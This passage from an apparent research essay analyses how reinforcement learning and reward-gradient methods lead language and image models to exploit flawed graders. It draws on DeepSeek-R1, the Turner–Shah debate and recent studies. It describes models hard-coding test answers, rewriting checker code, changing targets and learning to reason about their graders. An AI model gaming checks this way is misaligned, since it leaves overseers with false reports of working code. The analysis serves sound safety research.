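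The last step holds because the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by its value. Subtracting the baseline $b$, usually an average score, reduces the noise in the estimate. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ zero.

The software uses no derivative of $R$. It needs only a number for each sampled output, so the grader can be a compiler, a person or anything else that returns one.

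DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows the method at scale. In the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, the model writes 16 answers to each question. Answer matching and test cases supply one reward, and a second, with equal weight, is for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The software then converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" relative to the other answers in its group:

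$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The advantage replaces $R - b$ in the update. If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one answer succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, even if it is an exploit and the other 15 are honest attempts that failed. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0, and the rewards for that question don't change the model. The software also limits how much a batch of answers can change the model, and applies a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy, which it replaces every 400 steps.

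The grader scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step. Over those steps, the model's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This is good evidence for the premise that training involves strong selection, because a few simple checks were enough to produce most of that ability.

It also shows how little of the grader reaches the model. Two test suites could agree on all 5.3 million answers, but one might also wrongly pass a bizarre program the model never wrote. Given the same random choices, training with either suite would produce exactly the same model. The flaw makes a difference only if the model samples a program that triggers it.

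Training language models on automatic checks still worked this way in 2026, as in the work on pass-rate rewards that supplied the coding example.

The loss alone isn't always enough to tell which arrangement is in use. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, after a round of reinforcement learning on R1, DeepSeek had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and used them in supervised training on a mixture of about 800,000 examples. Supervised training uses cross-entropy, but here a grader has chosen many of the examples. If the kept answers are exactly those with a reward of 1, the first cross-entropy step on them has the same direction, on average, as a policy-gradient step with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. The grader has already selected for the errors in such data.

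A learned reward model can also serve as a black box. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. The first was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another DeepSeek model, and the second on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grader to raise its score. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports that image generators trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model also often exploit its loopholes instead of producing better pictures. Keeping the grader's internals out of the update doesn't prevent this, because the model can still sample outputs that the grader scores wrongly.

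### Passing gradients through the grader

Image generators make a more direct method possible. A diffusion model, the most common kind, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps until a picture is left. A reward model then looks at the picture and predicts how people would rate it. Both are neural networks, so software can work out how a small change to any parameter of the generator would change the score. As *ImageReFL* (2025) describes it, the loss is simply the reward model's score with its sign reversed:

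$$L(\theta) = -r(x_\theta, c), \qquad \nabla_\theta r(x_\theta, c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x_\theta, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $x_\theta$ is the finished picture. The software first works backwards through the reward model to find $\nabla_x r$, which gives how a small change to each pixel value would affect the score. It then works backwards through the generator to find which parameter changes would shift the pixels to raise the score. Carrying the gradient through all 50 steps makes it unstable. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used computing time most efficiently by going back through only the last step.

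A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so the reward model supplies 786,432 slopes for each picture, where a policy gradient would use a single score. Suppose each unit of change in a value raises or lowers the score by 0.001, with the sign varying between values. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction given by the gradient raises the score by about 7.9. Changing every value by 0.01 in random directions typically moves the score by about 0.009, up or down, because nearly all the effects cancel. Finding the first change from scores alone would take an enormous number of random trials, but the gradient gives it immediately.

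This is also how attackers fool image classifiers. An adversarial attack changes a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but the classifier gives a different answer. A standard way to find the change is to follow the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. For this reason, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats reward hacking in image generators as a form of adversarial attack. The main difference is that an attacker changes one picture, while training changes the generator and so affects every picture it makes afterwards.

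Clark and colleagues used their training method to carry out such an attack. They used an ordinary image classifier as the grader and rewarded the generator when, for example, the classifier labelled the generator's pictures of mice as cats. The generator learned to draw animals that were still mostly mouse-shaped but had cat-like textures. The researchers were trying to fool the grader here, but they used the same update as when they trained the generator to make pictures more attractive.

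The method is also efficient because it uses the reward's gradient. Clark and colleagues report that, on a score for visual appeal, it trains more than 200 times as fast as earlier reinforcement learning methods, which in their view discard useful information by ignoring that gradient. The gradient includes both changes that improve a picture and changes that only raise its score, and the software can't distinguish between them.

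Passing gradients through a grader works only if the grader's score changes smoothly. A test suite gives no useful gradient, because a program either passes a test or fails it. Text and other sequences of separate symbols are also a problem, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) gets around this second problem for DNA and proteins by replacing each choice of symbol with a weighted blend of the possible symbols while computing the gradient. The method can therefore be used outside image generation.

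### How much over-optimization the two methods cause

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 40 simple animal prompts. The reward was the LAION aesthetic score, which comes from a network trained to rate pictures from 1 to 10. To detect over-optimization, the paper also scores the pictures with ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences that takes the prompt into account. DRaFT, Clark and colleagues' method, passes gradients through the grader, while DDPO is a policy-gradient method. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

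| Method | Aesthetic score (trained on) | ImageReward (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) |
| DDPO, policy gradient | 6.83 (0.16) | 0.27 (1.01) |
| DRaFT, gradient through the grader | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) |
| DAV, search followed by supervised training | 8.04 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.21) |

DRaFT raised the score it was training on by 1.82 points, while the independent score fell by 0.71. The pictures also became more alike. The results for DRaFT and DDPO come from the last version saved before a severe collapse, so both would have done worse with longer training.

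The comparison with DDPO supports the adversarial picture less than one might expect. DDPO raised the aesthetic score by 1.43 points and lost 0.63 on ImageReward, a loss of about 0.44 per point gained, against 0.39 for DRaFT. The standard deviations are too wide for that difference to be meaningful. Gradients through the grader seem to have made over-optimization faster without making it clearly worse at a given score. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, also found that methods using the reward's gradient reached high aesthetic scores but became sharply worse at prompt matching and variety, while DDPO failed to reach comparable scores.

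The last row of the table raises a different problem for reasoning only from the strength of optimization. DAV, Lee and colleagues' own method, searches for high-scoring pictures while staying fairly close to what the current generator would produce, then trains the generator on what it finds. It reached the highest aesthetic score of the four without lowering ImageReward. Turner argued against Shah that the details of an optimization process can change the conclusions, and here they did. The aesthetic score alone would not have shown which pictures had got worse.

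Some direct evidence suggests that the slopes themselves cause trouble. Kim and Sim measured how far a reward model's score fell when they shifted each picture slightly in the worst direction. During one kind of tuning, larger falls went with lower ratings from two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Many things change together during training, so the correlations alone prove little. But Kim and Sim also changed the reward, training on an estimate of the lowest score near each picture and near the generator's current settings. They tested this on AlignProp, a method from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023). On one set of prompts, ordinary AlignProp lowered one of the outside ratings from 20.55 to 20.21, while the changed reward raised it to 21.53.

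The score that AlignProp was training on also rose further with the changed reward, to 32.02 instead of 24.93. If sharp slopes had only supplied false reward, removing them should have lowered that score, so the change probably improved the optimization in general as well as making the grader harder to exploit. Two other methods that pass gradients through the grader improved all three ratings even without the change. Such methods can find a grader's flaws efficiently, but they sometimes find real improvements first.

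Practitioners routinely guard against this danger. The AlignProp paper stops training at the seventh epoch when using the aesthetic score, because pictures can stop matching their prompts beyond a certain score. *VARD* (2025) reports that this kind of tuning can produce noise-like textures without a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the learned changes after training worked best. These measures limit how far the generator moves without changing the grader.

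### Which form of the argument applies

| Arrangement | What the grader scores | What the update receives from the grader | How grading errors enter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on fixed examples | The model's probabilities for labels recorded beforehand | The recorded label for each example | The model copies them where they occur, at about the rate at which they occur |
| Policy gradient | Outputs the model has just sampled | One number per output | Overrated outputs become more likely after the model samples them |
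| Gradient through the grader | Outputs the model has just generated | The slope of the score for every part of the output | Outputs move in directions where the score rises falsely, even if the model has never sampled anything there |

For supervised learning, the reply to Turner amounts to advice to label accurately. Wrong labels do harm, but the loss is lowest when the model matches the labels, so training doesn't reward the model for finding an input that would fool the labeller more badly. The optimizer's curse doesn't apply either, because nothing picks the highest of many noisy scores. Both conclusions change if a grader selected the examples.

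With policy gradients, the weak conclusion holds in full, and training strengthens any exploit that the model samples. This case also best fits Turner's own account. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* says that rewarding an agent for putting away trash reinforces the computations that produced those actions, which fits the policy-gradient formula. To conclude that the grader must be robust to everything, one still has to show that sampling will eventually reach every flaw.

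The reply is strongest when gradients pass through the grader. The grader's slopes then help to set the direction of the update, not just its size. Training can therefore move the model towards something it has never done, so it would be wrong to call this reinforcement of past behaviour. A designer who uses this method needs a grader that is accurate both about the outputs it scores and about which small changes would improve them. But slopes are local, so at an ordinary picture they contain no information about a flaw that lies far away across flat or falling scores. The strong conclusion therefore doesn't follow here either.

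Tests and answer checks have no usable gradients, and even with its learned reward models, DeepSeek used only the scores. So for language models trained this way, the strong conclusion depends mainly on which outputs the model comes to sample.

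## Whether small steps and limited exploration keep training from finding exploits

Training takes small steps, and reinforcement learning rewards only what the model samples. An exploit that the model almost never writes could therefore go undiscovered for a whole training run, however highly the grader would score it. If most exploits are like this, a grader can have many flaws that never affect training.

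### Turner's argument from exploration

Turner makes a similar argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), starting with an algorithm that would find any exploit. Value iteration keeps a table that estimates the future reward from each possible state of the world. Each update raises the estimate for any state that is one step away from a better one. With repeated updates, a large reward anywhere raises the estimate for every state from which the agent could reach it. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough updates, the agent travels there to take it.

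Mathematicians have proved that such algorithms end up with the best possible policy under certain conditions, one of which is that the algorithm takes every state and action into account. People don't meet that condition, because someone who has never tried a drug has had no reward from it to learn from. If they did, Turner points out, your brain's learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. Turner expects that capable AI systems in the real world won't meet it either, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

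That reason applies more to a robot than to a coding model. A coding model's programs run in a sandbox, where even a very bad one wastes only a second of computing time, so its trainers can let it try almost anything. The main limit on its exploration is its own policy, which gives nearly all possible programs a negligible probability.

Turner also considers an agent that presses its own reward button while exploring early in training. Training would make it press the button again, so Turner advises keeping the button away until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. This works for a button because the trainer knows where it is, but trainers can't keep a model away from a flaw in a test suite that they don't know about.

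The essay mainly argues a different point, that trained agents probably won't come to value reward for its own sake. Turner has since stressed that a model can hard-code the answers to unit tests without valuing reward. In 2023 Turner also added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods. The writer Gwern's broader objection, as *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports it, is that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, uses the rules of a board game to look ahead and can choose a winning move it has never played. Limited exploration gives much less protection against a system that can do this.

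### An example with two actions

Suppose a model can take an ordinary action, which earns a reward of 1, or an exploit, which earns 2. It has one adjustable number, or logit, for each action, and it picks the exploit with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_O}}.$$

Under this rule, known as a softmax, neither probability is ever exactly zero. The average reward is $1 + p$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$ with respect to the exploit's logit $z_E$, and $-p(1-p)$ with respect to the ordinary action's logit $z_O$. If training follows the exact gradient at a unit rate, the gap between the logits, $g = z_E - z_O$, grows at

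$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2p(1-p).$$

Starting from a probability $p_0$ below one half, the exploit reaches even odds after a time

$$T = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

Real training has no exact gradient and relies on samples. The chance that $n$ samples include the exploit at least once is $1-(1-p_0)^n$.

| Starting probability of the exploit | Chance that 10,000 samples include it | Time to even odds with exact gradients |
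|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.99% | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 506 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | About 500,000 |

In the last row, raising the probability from one in a million to two in a million takes up half of the time. A planner that knew both rewards would choose the exploit at once in every row, because 2 is more than 1. The planner and the training process use the same flawed grader, but only the training process depends on where the model starts.

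Practical methods change the speed of an exploit's growth more than the pattern. If the software normalizes rewards within groups of 16, as DeepSeek's does, the exploit's early growth is about four times as fast, but its probability still takes about 130,000 units of time to rise from one in a million to one half.

The rule that training strengthens only what the model has tried also has an exception. Some methods give failed outputs a negative reward, which makes them less likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so outputs the model has never tried become slightly more likely. These include exploits, but an untried exploit gains no more than an equally likely untried mistake.

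In this example, training with exact gradients eventually leads to the exploit from any starting point. Small steps only delay this, which protects the designers only if training ends first. In a real network, a region of lower scores may also keep small steps from ever reaching an exploit.

### Evidence that training misses the lowest loss

In the exchange with Shah about `backward`, Turner claimed that SGD does not reliably find the lowest loss a network could achieve. The evidence came from Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, who pointed to an appendix of DeepMind's 2021 paper on its language model Gopher. The appendix compares two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one trained directly on text and the other distilled, which here means trained to imitate a model with 7.1 billion parameters. The distilled model was better. Since the two smaller models were the same size, direct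 training could in principle have reached the better settings too, but it didn't.

This is good evidence against the literal claim that SGD minimizes loss, but much weaker evidence that training won't find exploits. Training can reach an exploit without reaching the lowest possible loss, as long as a series of improving steps leads there from the model's starting point. Small steps also don't favour honest behaviour over exploits. If training misses a clever exploit because it is too far away, it may miss a clever solution for the same reason.

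Shah replied that such details had not been shown to change any conclusion. That seems right about the distillation evidence, because a model that falls short of the lowest loss may still exploit its grader thoroughly. But in the two-action example, the details do change a conclusion. Training raises the score in every row of the table, yet one exploit takes over in 7 units of time and another needs half a million, a difference that would matter to a designer with limited time.

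### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies them

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, a trained model should rarely solve problems that its starting model could never solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

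$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 8 answers to each of 128 problems, which comes to about 460,000 answers by step 450. The results on the training problems were:

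| Training step | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. In a similar comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

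Such results could be inflated by models that reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that both kinds of model gave valid reasoning for most of them. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the starting model is weaker. The starting model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems.

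Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the cause. Systems that learned Go or Atari games by reinforcement learning often started from nothing and kept finding new strategies. Language has vastly more possible moves, so a model starting from nothing would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible text likely, but it also means most outputs far from the model's habits are nonsense and earn nothing.

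Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing because the rewards are all equal. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then tried three rounds of training in which each model first learned from a stronger model's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the starting models, so the outside examples helped the models solve problems that their own sampling had not.

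*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the shrinking range to excessive training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can hardly improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In one run, three-quarters of the training raised the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

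Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that their starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all 8 attempts had just failed, the model could solve a wider range of problems on hard benchmarks than the starting model could. Their method gives each failure a reward of −1 without normalizing it away, so the model learned by moving away from what it had tried. This is the exception described earlier, and here it led the model to correct answers that it had not been sampling. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems.

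Larger models may behave differently. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model went through an early "discovery" phase in training, when it became able to solve more problems, and then a long "sharpening" phase, when it became more reliable on the problems it could already solve. The paper also reports that, on a smaller model, algorithms that gave more weight to unlikely pieces of text learned faster but were less stable. Those algorithms would presumably also speed up the growth of a rare exploit.

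*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) explains how training that only amplifies existing behaviour could still produce something new. If training improves the steps of a task separately, the model can combine them into solutions it had never produced. For example, a model that gets each of a task's six steps right 10 per cent of the time completes the task once in a million attempts on average. If practice on other problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 53 per cent of the time.

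Limited sampling can also keep training from finding an answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses a model with two kinds of answer, one of them correct but rare. With a limited number of samples, training can settle on the wrong kind before the correct one ever appears. The same can happen with exploits, which helps the designers if the exploit is the rare answer but hurts them if the exploit is common and the honest solution is rare.

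*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a consensus that the outcome depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do, and may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax policy gives every possible text some probability, so a "new" ability is one that was too rare to show up in the test. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it within 256. If training makes it solve the problem half the time, one researcher could call this a new ability and another could call it amplification.

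Training can often produce exploits just by amplifying what the starting model already does. Programs that hard-code a few expected answers are much easier to write than solutions to contest problems, and a starting model may write them often enough for training to make them more common. The finding by Yue and colleagues is therefore some reassurance about elaborate exploits that the model would hardly ever write, but very little about simple ones.

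### How a rare exploit becomes common

A large training run can produce even rare exploits. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer has a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once among the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's run. At one in a billion, the chance is only 0.5 per cent. A single appearance isn't enough to make the exploit common, because one update raises its probability only a little, and it may not appear again for another million answers.

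Counting answers can underestimate how much a model tries, since an agent may try many things within one attempt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models playing ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. The models often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again, from memory and without any change to their parameters.

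Training also reaches a rare exploit more easily if part of the exploit earns reward. Suppose an exploit needs two unusual moves, each with its own pair of logits and a starting probability of one in 1,000. If the model earns an extra point only for making both moves, training with exact gradients takes about 250,000 units of time to make the exploit likely. If the first move alone earns a point and the second adds another, training takes about 1,000 units.

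Of the two rewards for code in the opening example, only the pass-rate reward gives any credit to a program that hard-codes the answer to one test out of ten. This partial credit makes the reward easier to exploit a piece at a time, but it also helps the model learn real solutions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for graders that score answers against a list of criteria. Models gradually learned to exploit the graders' biases, and how long this took depended on how closely a bias was tied to the task.

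The two-action example also leaves out that a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an exploit rewarded on one problem can become more likely on others where the model has never tried it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19.3 million sampled programs. In some runs, a loophole let the model write its own version of the function that tests its program. In others, a different loophole let it earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the problem.

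The researchers recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's programs were exploits. The starting rate of exploits did not determine when this happened. Some models that rarely exploited the loophole at first reached this point sooner than others that exploited it more often, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results. Generating more programs for each problem could make exploits dominant sooner, as expected from the sampling argument. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator to choose four orderings of the problems that were predicted to delay exploits. In real training with those orderings, exploits became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard ones.

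Putting easy problems first made exploits dominant earlier than many other orders did. The researchers suggest this happens because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where correct programs are rare and compete little with exploits. This fits the earlier example in which an exploit outgrew the working program only on the harder problem.

In the runs with visible example tests, most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated. A mistake that happens to pass one problem's examples probably won't help with the next problem, whereas hard-coding works wherever the examples are visible. One hard-coded program, which was supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid, returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for all others. In the simulator's estimates, exploits of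 this grid problem also did the most to encourage exploits on other problems.

All this depends on what the model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the essay had not analysed. Because of this, Turner has since dropped the essay's argument that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, when its main values were forming. A language model already knows what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Similarly, a model that has read a lot of code and discussion of code may know many ways to cheat a test suite without having discovered any by trial and error.

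Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such knowledge directly in *Countdown-Code*. Their task is based on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one with the problem and one with the code that checks the answer, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the checker. A separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether it solved the original problem.

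Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six became better at the game, even though the loophole was easy to see. This is the best evidence here that limited exploration can keep models from exploiting a flawed grader.

The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including some that cheated, which made up 1.2 per cent of the examples, or fewer than 200. After training on these examples, the models still almost never cheated, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In two of them, cheating rates peaked at 80 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. One model of similar size, Llama3.1-8B, never learned the exploit.

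In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. The models began to cheat sooner with 10 or 20 per cent than with 5 per cent. The examples also seem to have affected which exploit the models used. One model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always cheated by changing the problem, usually by replacing the target with a number it could reach, while one that had seen the cheating examples rewrote the checker in nearly every case. Both models could have used either exploit throughout.

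## Selection by training compared with an agent's search for exploits

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model has produced it. An agent that understands its grader can instead read the grader's code, work out what would fool it and write the exploit at the first attempt. Defenders of Turner's position therefore argue that training is a much smaller threat to a grader than such an agent is. Gradient descent has no model of the grader and no aim. Turner calls it silly to say that gradient descent has a terminal motivation, meaning something it wants for its own sake.

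The minimal grader for code gives full marks to any program that ends the test process with exit code zero. If a model writes such a program once in a million attempts, training needs about a million attempts to reward it once, but a programmer who reads the grader's few lines can see the flaw and use it straight away.

This is a good argument about gradient descent. But training produces agents, so we also need to know whether training on a flawed grader tends to produce agents that study graders.

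### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process builds options, gets a score for each and tries again, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one run, in which every action counts and affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile, for instance, steers by its sensors and can't try several flights and keep the best. A thermostat is also a controller, though it never compares options.

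Demski counts SGD as selection, even though its scores are noisy. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler kind of selection, in which a model writes $n$ answers and software keeps the highest-scoring one. It filters only once, so it can't build on earlier successes as SGD does.

A planning agent fits both descriptions. Demski gives the example of a chess program, which can't take back its moves in a real game but chooses each one by comparing many possibilities internally. In this broad sense, an agent's deliberate search for exploits is selection too. It differs from training in what scores the options:

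| Process | What it compares | What scores the options | What it needs to find an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with a reward | Outputs sampled during training | The real grader | The model must produce the exploit, usually many times |
| Best-of-n sampling | $n$ finished outputs | The real grader | One of the $n$ outputs must be an exploit |
| Planning agent | Imagined actions | The agent's own model of the world | The agent must predict that the exploit would work |

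An agent can find an exploit that nobody has ever rewarded, but the exploit may fail if the agent is wrong about its environment, such as how the tests run. Every exploit that training has rewarded has already worked on the real grader.

Some selection algorithms, such as the estimation-of-distribution algorithms Demski mentions, build a model of where good options lie. When each test takes a lot of resources, it may be worth using such a model to plan the most informative next test. SGD does neither, but the network it trains may have a model of the grader. In that case, the network's own search determines what it tries, and SGD strengthens whatever worked.

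### What makes an agent a grader-optimizer

Shah and Turner's exchange about `backward` grew out of a dispute over Turner's program for a diamond-valuing agent. In the program, `diamondShard` rates each change to the plan; "shard" is Turner's word for a learned influence on decisions. In the comments on *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Shah divided the program into an optimizer, the loop that proposes and keeps changes, and a grader, `diamondShard`. Shah said that if the program was a grader-optimizer, it looked like one that might work, and asked what change would make it one if it wasn't.

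Turner's first answer was to replace `diamondShard` with `diamondShardShard`, which rates a plan by how highly `diamondShard` would rate it. As Shah wrote out the two functions, `diamondShard` looks up the number of diamonds in the agent's prediction, and `diamondShardShard` looks up the predicted output of a diamond grader. The rest of the planner is the same, so the search is equally strong in both. Both depend on something noticing when a plan would fool an evaluator. Shah thought that even the agent aiming at the grader's output might work out fine, as long as the grader gave low ratings to plans that would trick or replace it.

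Turner replied that the agents would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently and also come up with different ones, because their concerns have led them to learn different things. Similarly, an agent that has earned its rewards by raising a diamond grader's output will have learned tricks for doing so, and may readily think of studying the grader's code. An agent that has earned its rewards by getting diamonds will mostly think of plans involving diamonds, and Turner would be surprised if it thought of attacking its own evaluator.

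That seems right about the finished agents, but the argument then turns to how they were trained. A trainer can't reward diamonds without some way of detecting them, so an agent that earns rewards for diamonds also earns them for setting off the detector. What it learns depends on how often the detector was wrong and on what the agent understood at the time. As Shah objected, Turner's comparison took the agents' training histories for granted.

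Shah also suggested two definitions of a grader-optimizer. In the first, the planner and the grader both aim for a high output from the grader, so the grader itself approves of plans to trick it. Turner rejected this because, in the diamond example, the module that gets fooled does not influence the agent's choices. In the second, the planner explicitly thinks about the grader and how to fool it. Shah saw a problem with this definition, since Turner expects value-driven agents to protect their own evaluators from misleading inputs, which requires thinking about those evaluators.

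Shah wanted a definition that would cover approval-directed agents, which choose whatever an overseer would rate highly, but exclude Turner's program. The definition also had to explain why disaster was likely, with a reason that didn't apply equally to value-driven agents. Turner tried several wordings. In one, a grader-optimizer makes plans around how the grader would evaluate them, while other agents just use a grader to make a plan more or less likely to be chosen. Turner thought none of them was sufficient, and admitted some confusion about exactly where the distinction lay.

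Turner has since defined a related term, "reward optimizer", as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. We could test the coding model by letting it choose between a working program that the tests will wrongly reject and a broken one that they will wrongly accept. This behavioural definition seems more useful than the earlier ones, because it doesn't require deciding which part of a network is the planner and which is the grader.

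### From a rewarded exploit to reasoning about the grader

Suppose the coding model reasons in writing before it answers. If $r$ is the reasoning and $y$ the program, the log-probability of the whole attempt is

$$\log \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The reward multiplies the gradient of the whole sum, so it strengthens the reasoning along with the program. Training could then produce an agent that studies its grader in a few steps:

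1. The model hard-codes the answers to some visible tests, perhaps without any thought about grading. The program passes, and training makes such programs more common.
2. On another problem the tests are hidden, so the same trick fails. In a few attempts, the model first considers what the tests are likely to check, and these attempts pass more often.
3. Training strengthens this reasoning. Since the reasoning helps with many different graders, it gains from rewards on many different problems.
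4. The model now considers the grader whenever it meets a new problem, and finds exploits that it would hardly ever have written before.

After the last step, limited exploration gives much less protection. In the earlier example with two actions, an exploit that started with a probability of one in a million took half a million units of time to reach even odds. A model that reasons about its grader may write the same exploit on most attempts, even if training has never rewarded it.

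The third step depends on whether reasoning about the grader pays better than ordinary practice. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the model can get better at both kinds of attempt. A simplified version has $N$ kinds of problem. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt includes the reasoning, $a$ the success rate with it and $b$ the success rate without it. Assume that $a$ is fixed, that the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over fully between kinds of problem, and that ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all. If $z$ and $v$ are the log-odds of $p$ and $b$, training with exact gradients gives

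$$\frac{dz}{dt} = N\,p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = (1-p)\,b(1-b).$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts include the reasoning at first, and that these succeed 50 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the rest. With one kind of problem, ordinary practice closes this gap in about 3.6 units of time, while $p$, the share of attempts that include the reasoning, stays close to 1 per cent. With 1,000 kinds, $p$ reaches 50 per cent in less than 0.6 units, when the success rate without the reasoning has risen only to 32 per cent. The switch between these two outcomes comes at a little under 300 kinds of problem, or nearly ten times as many if the reasoning is ten times rarer at the start.

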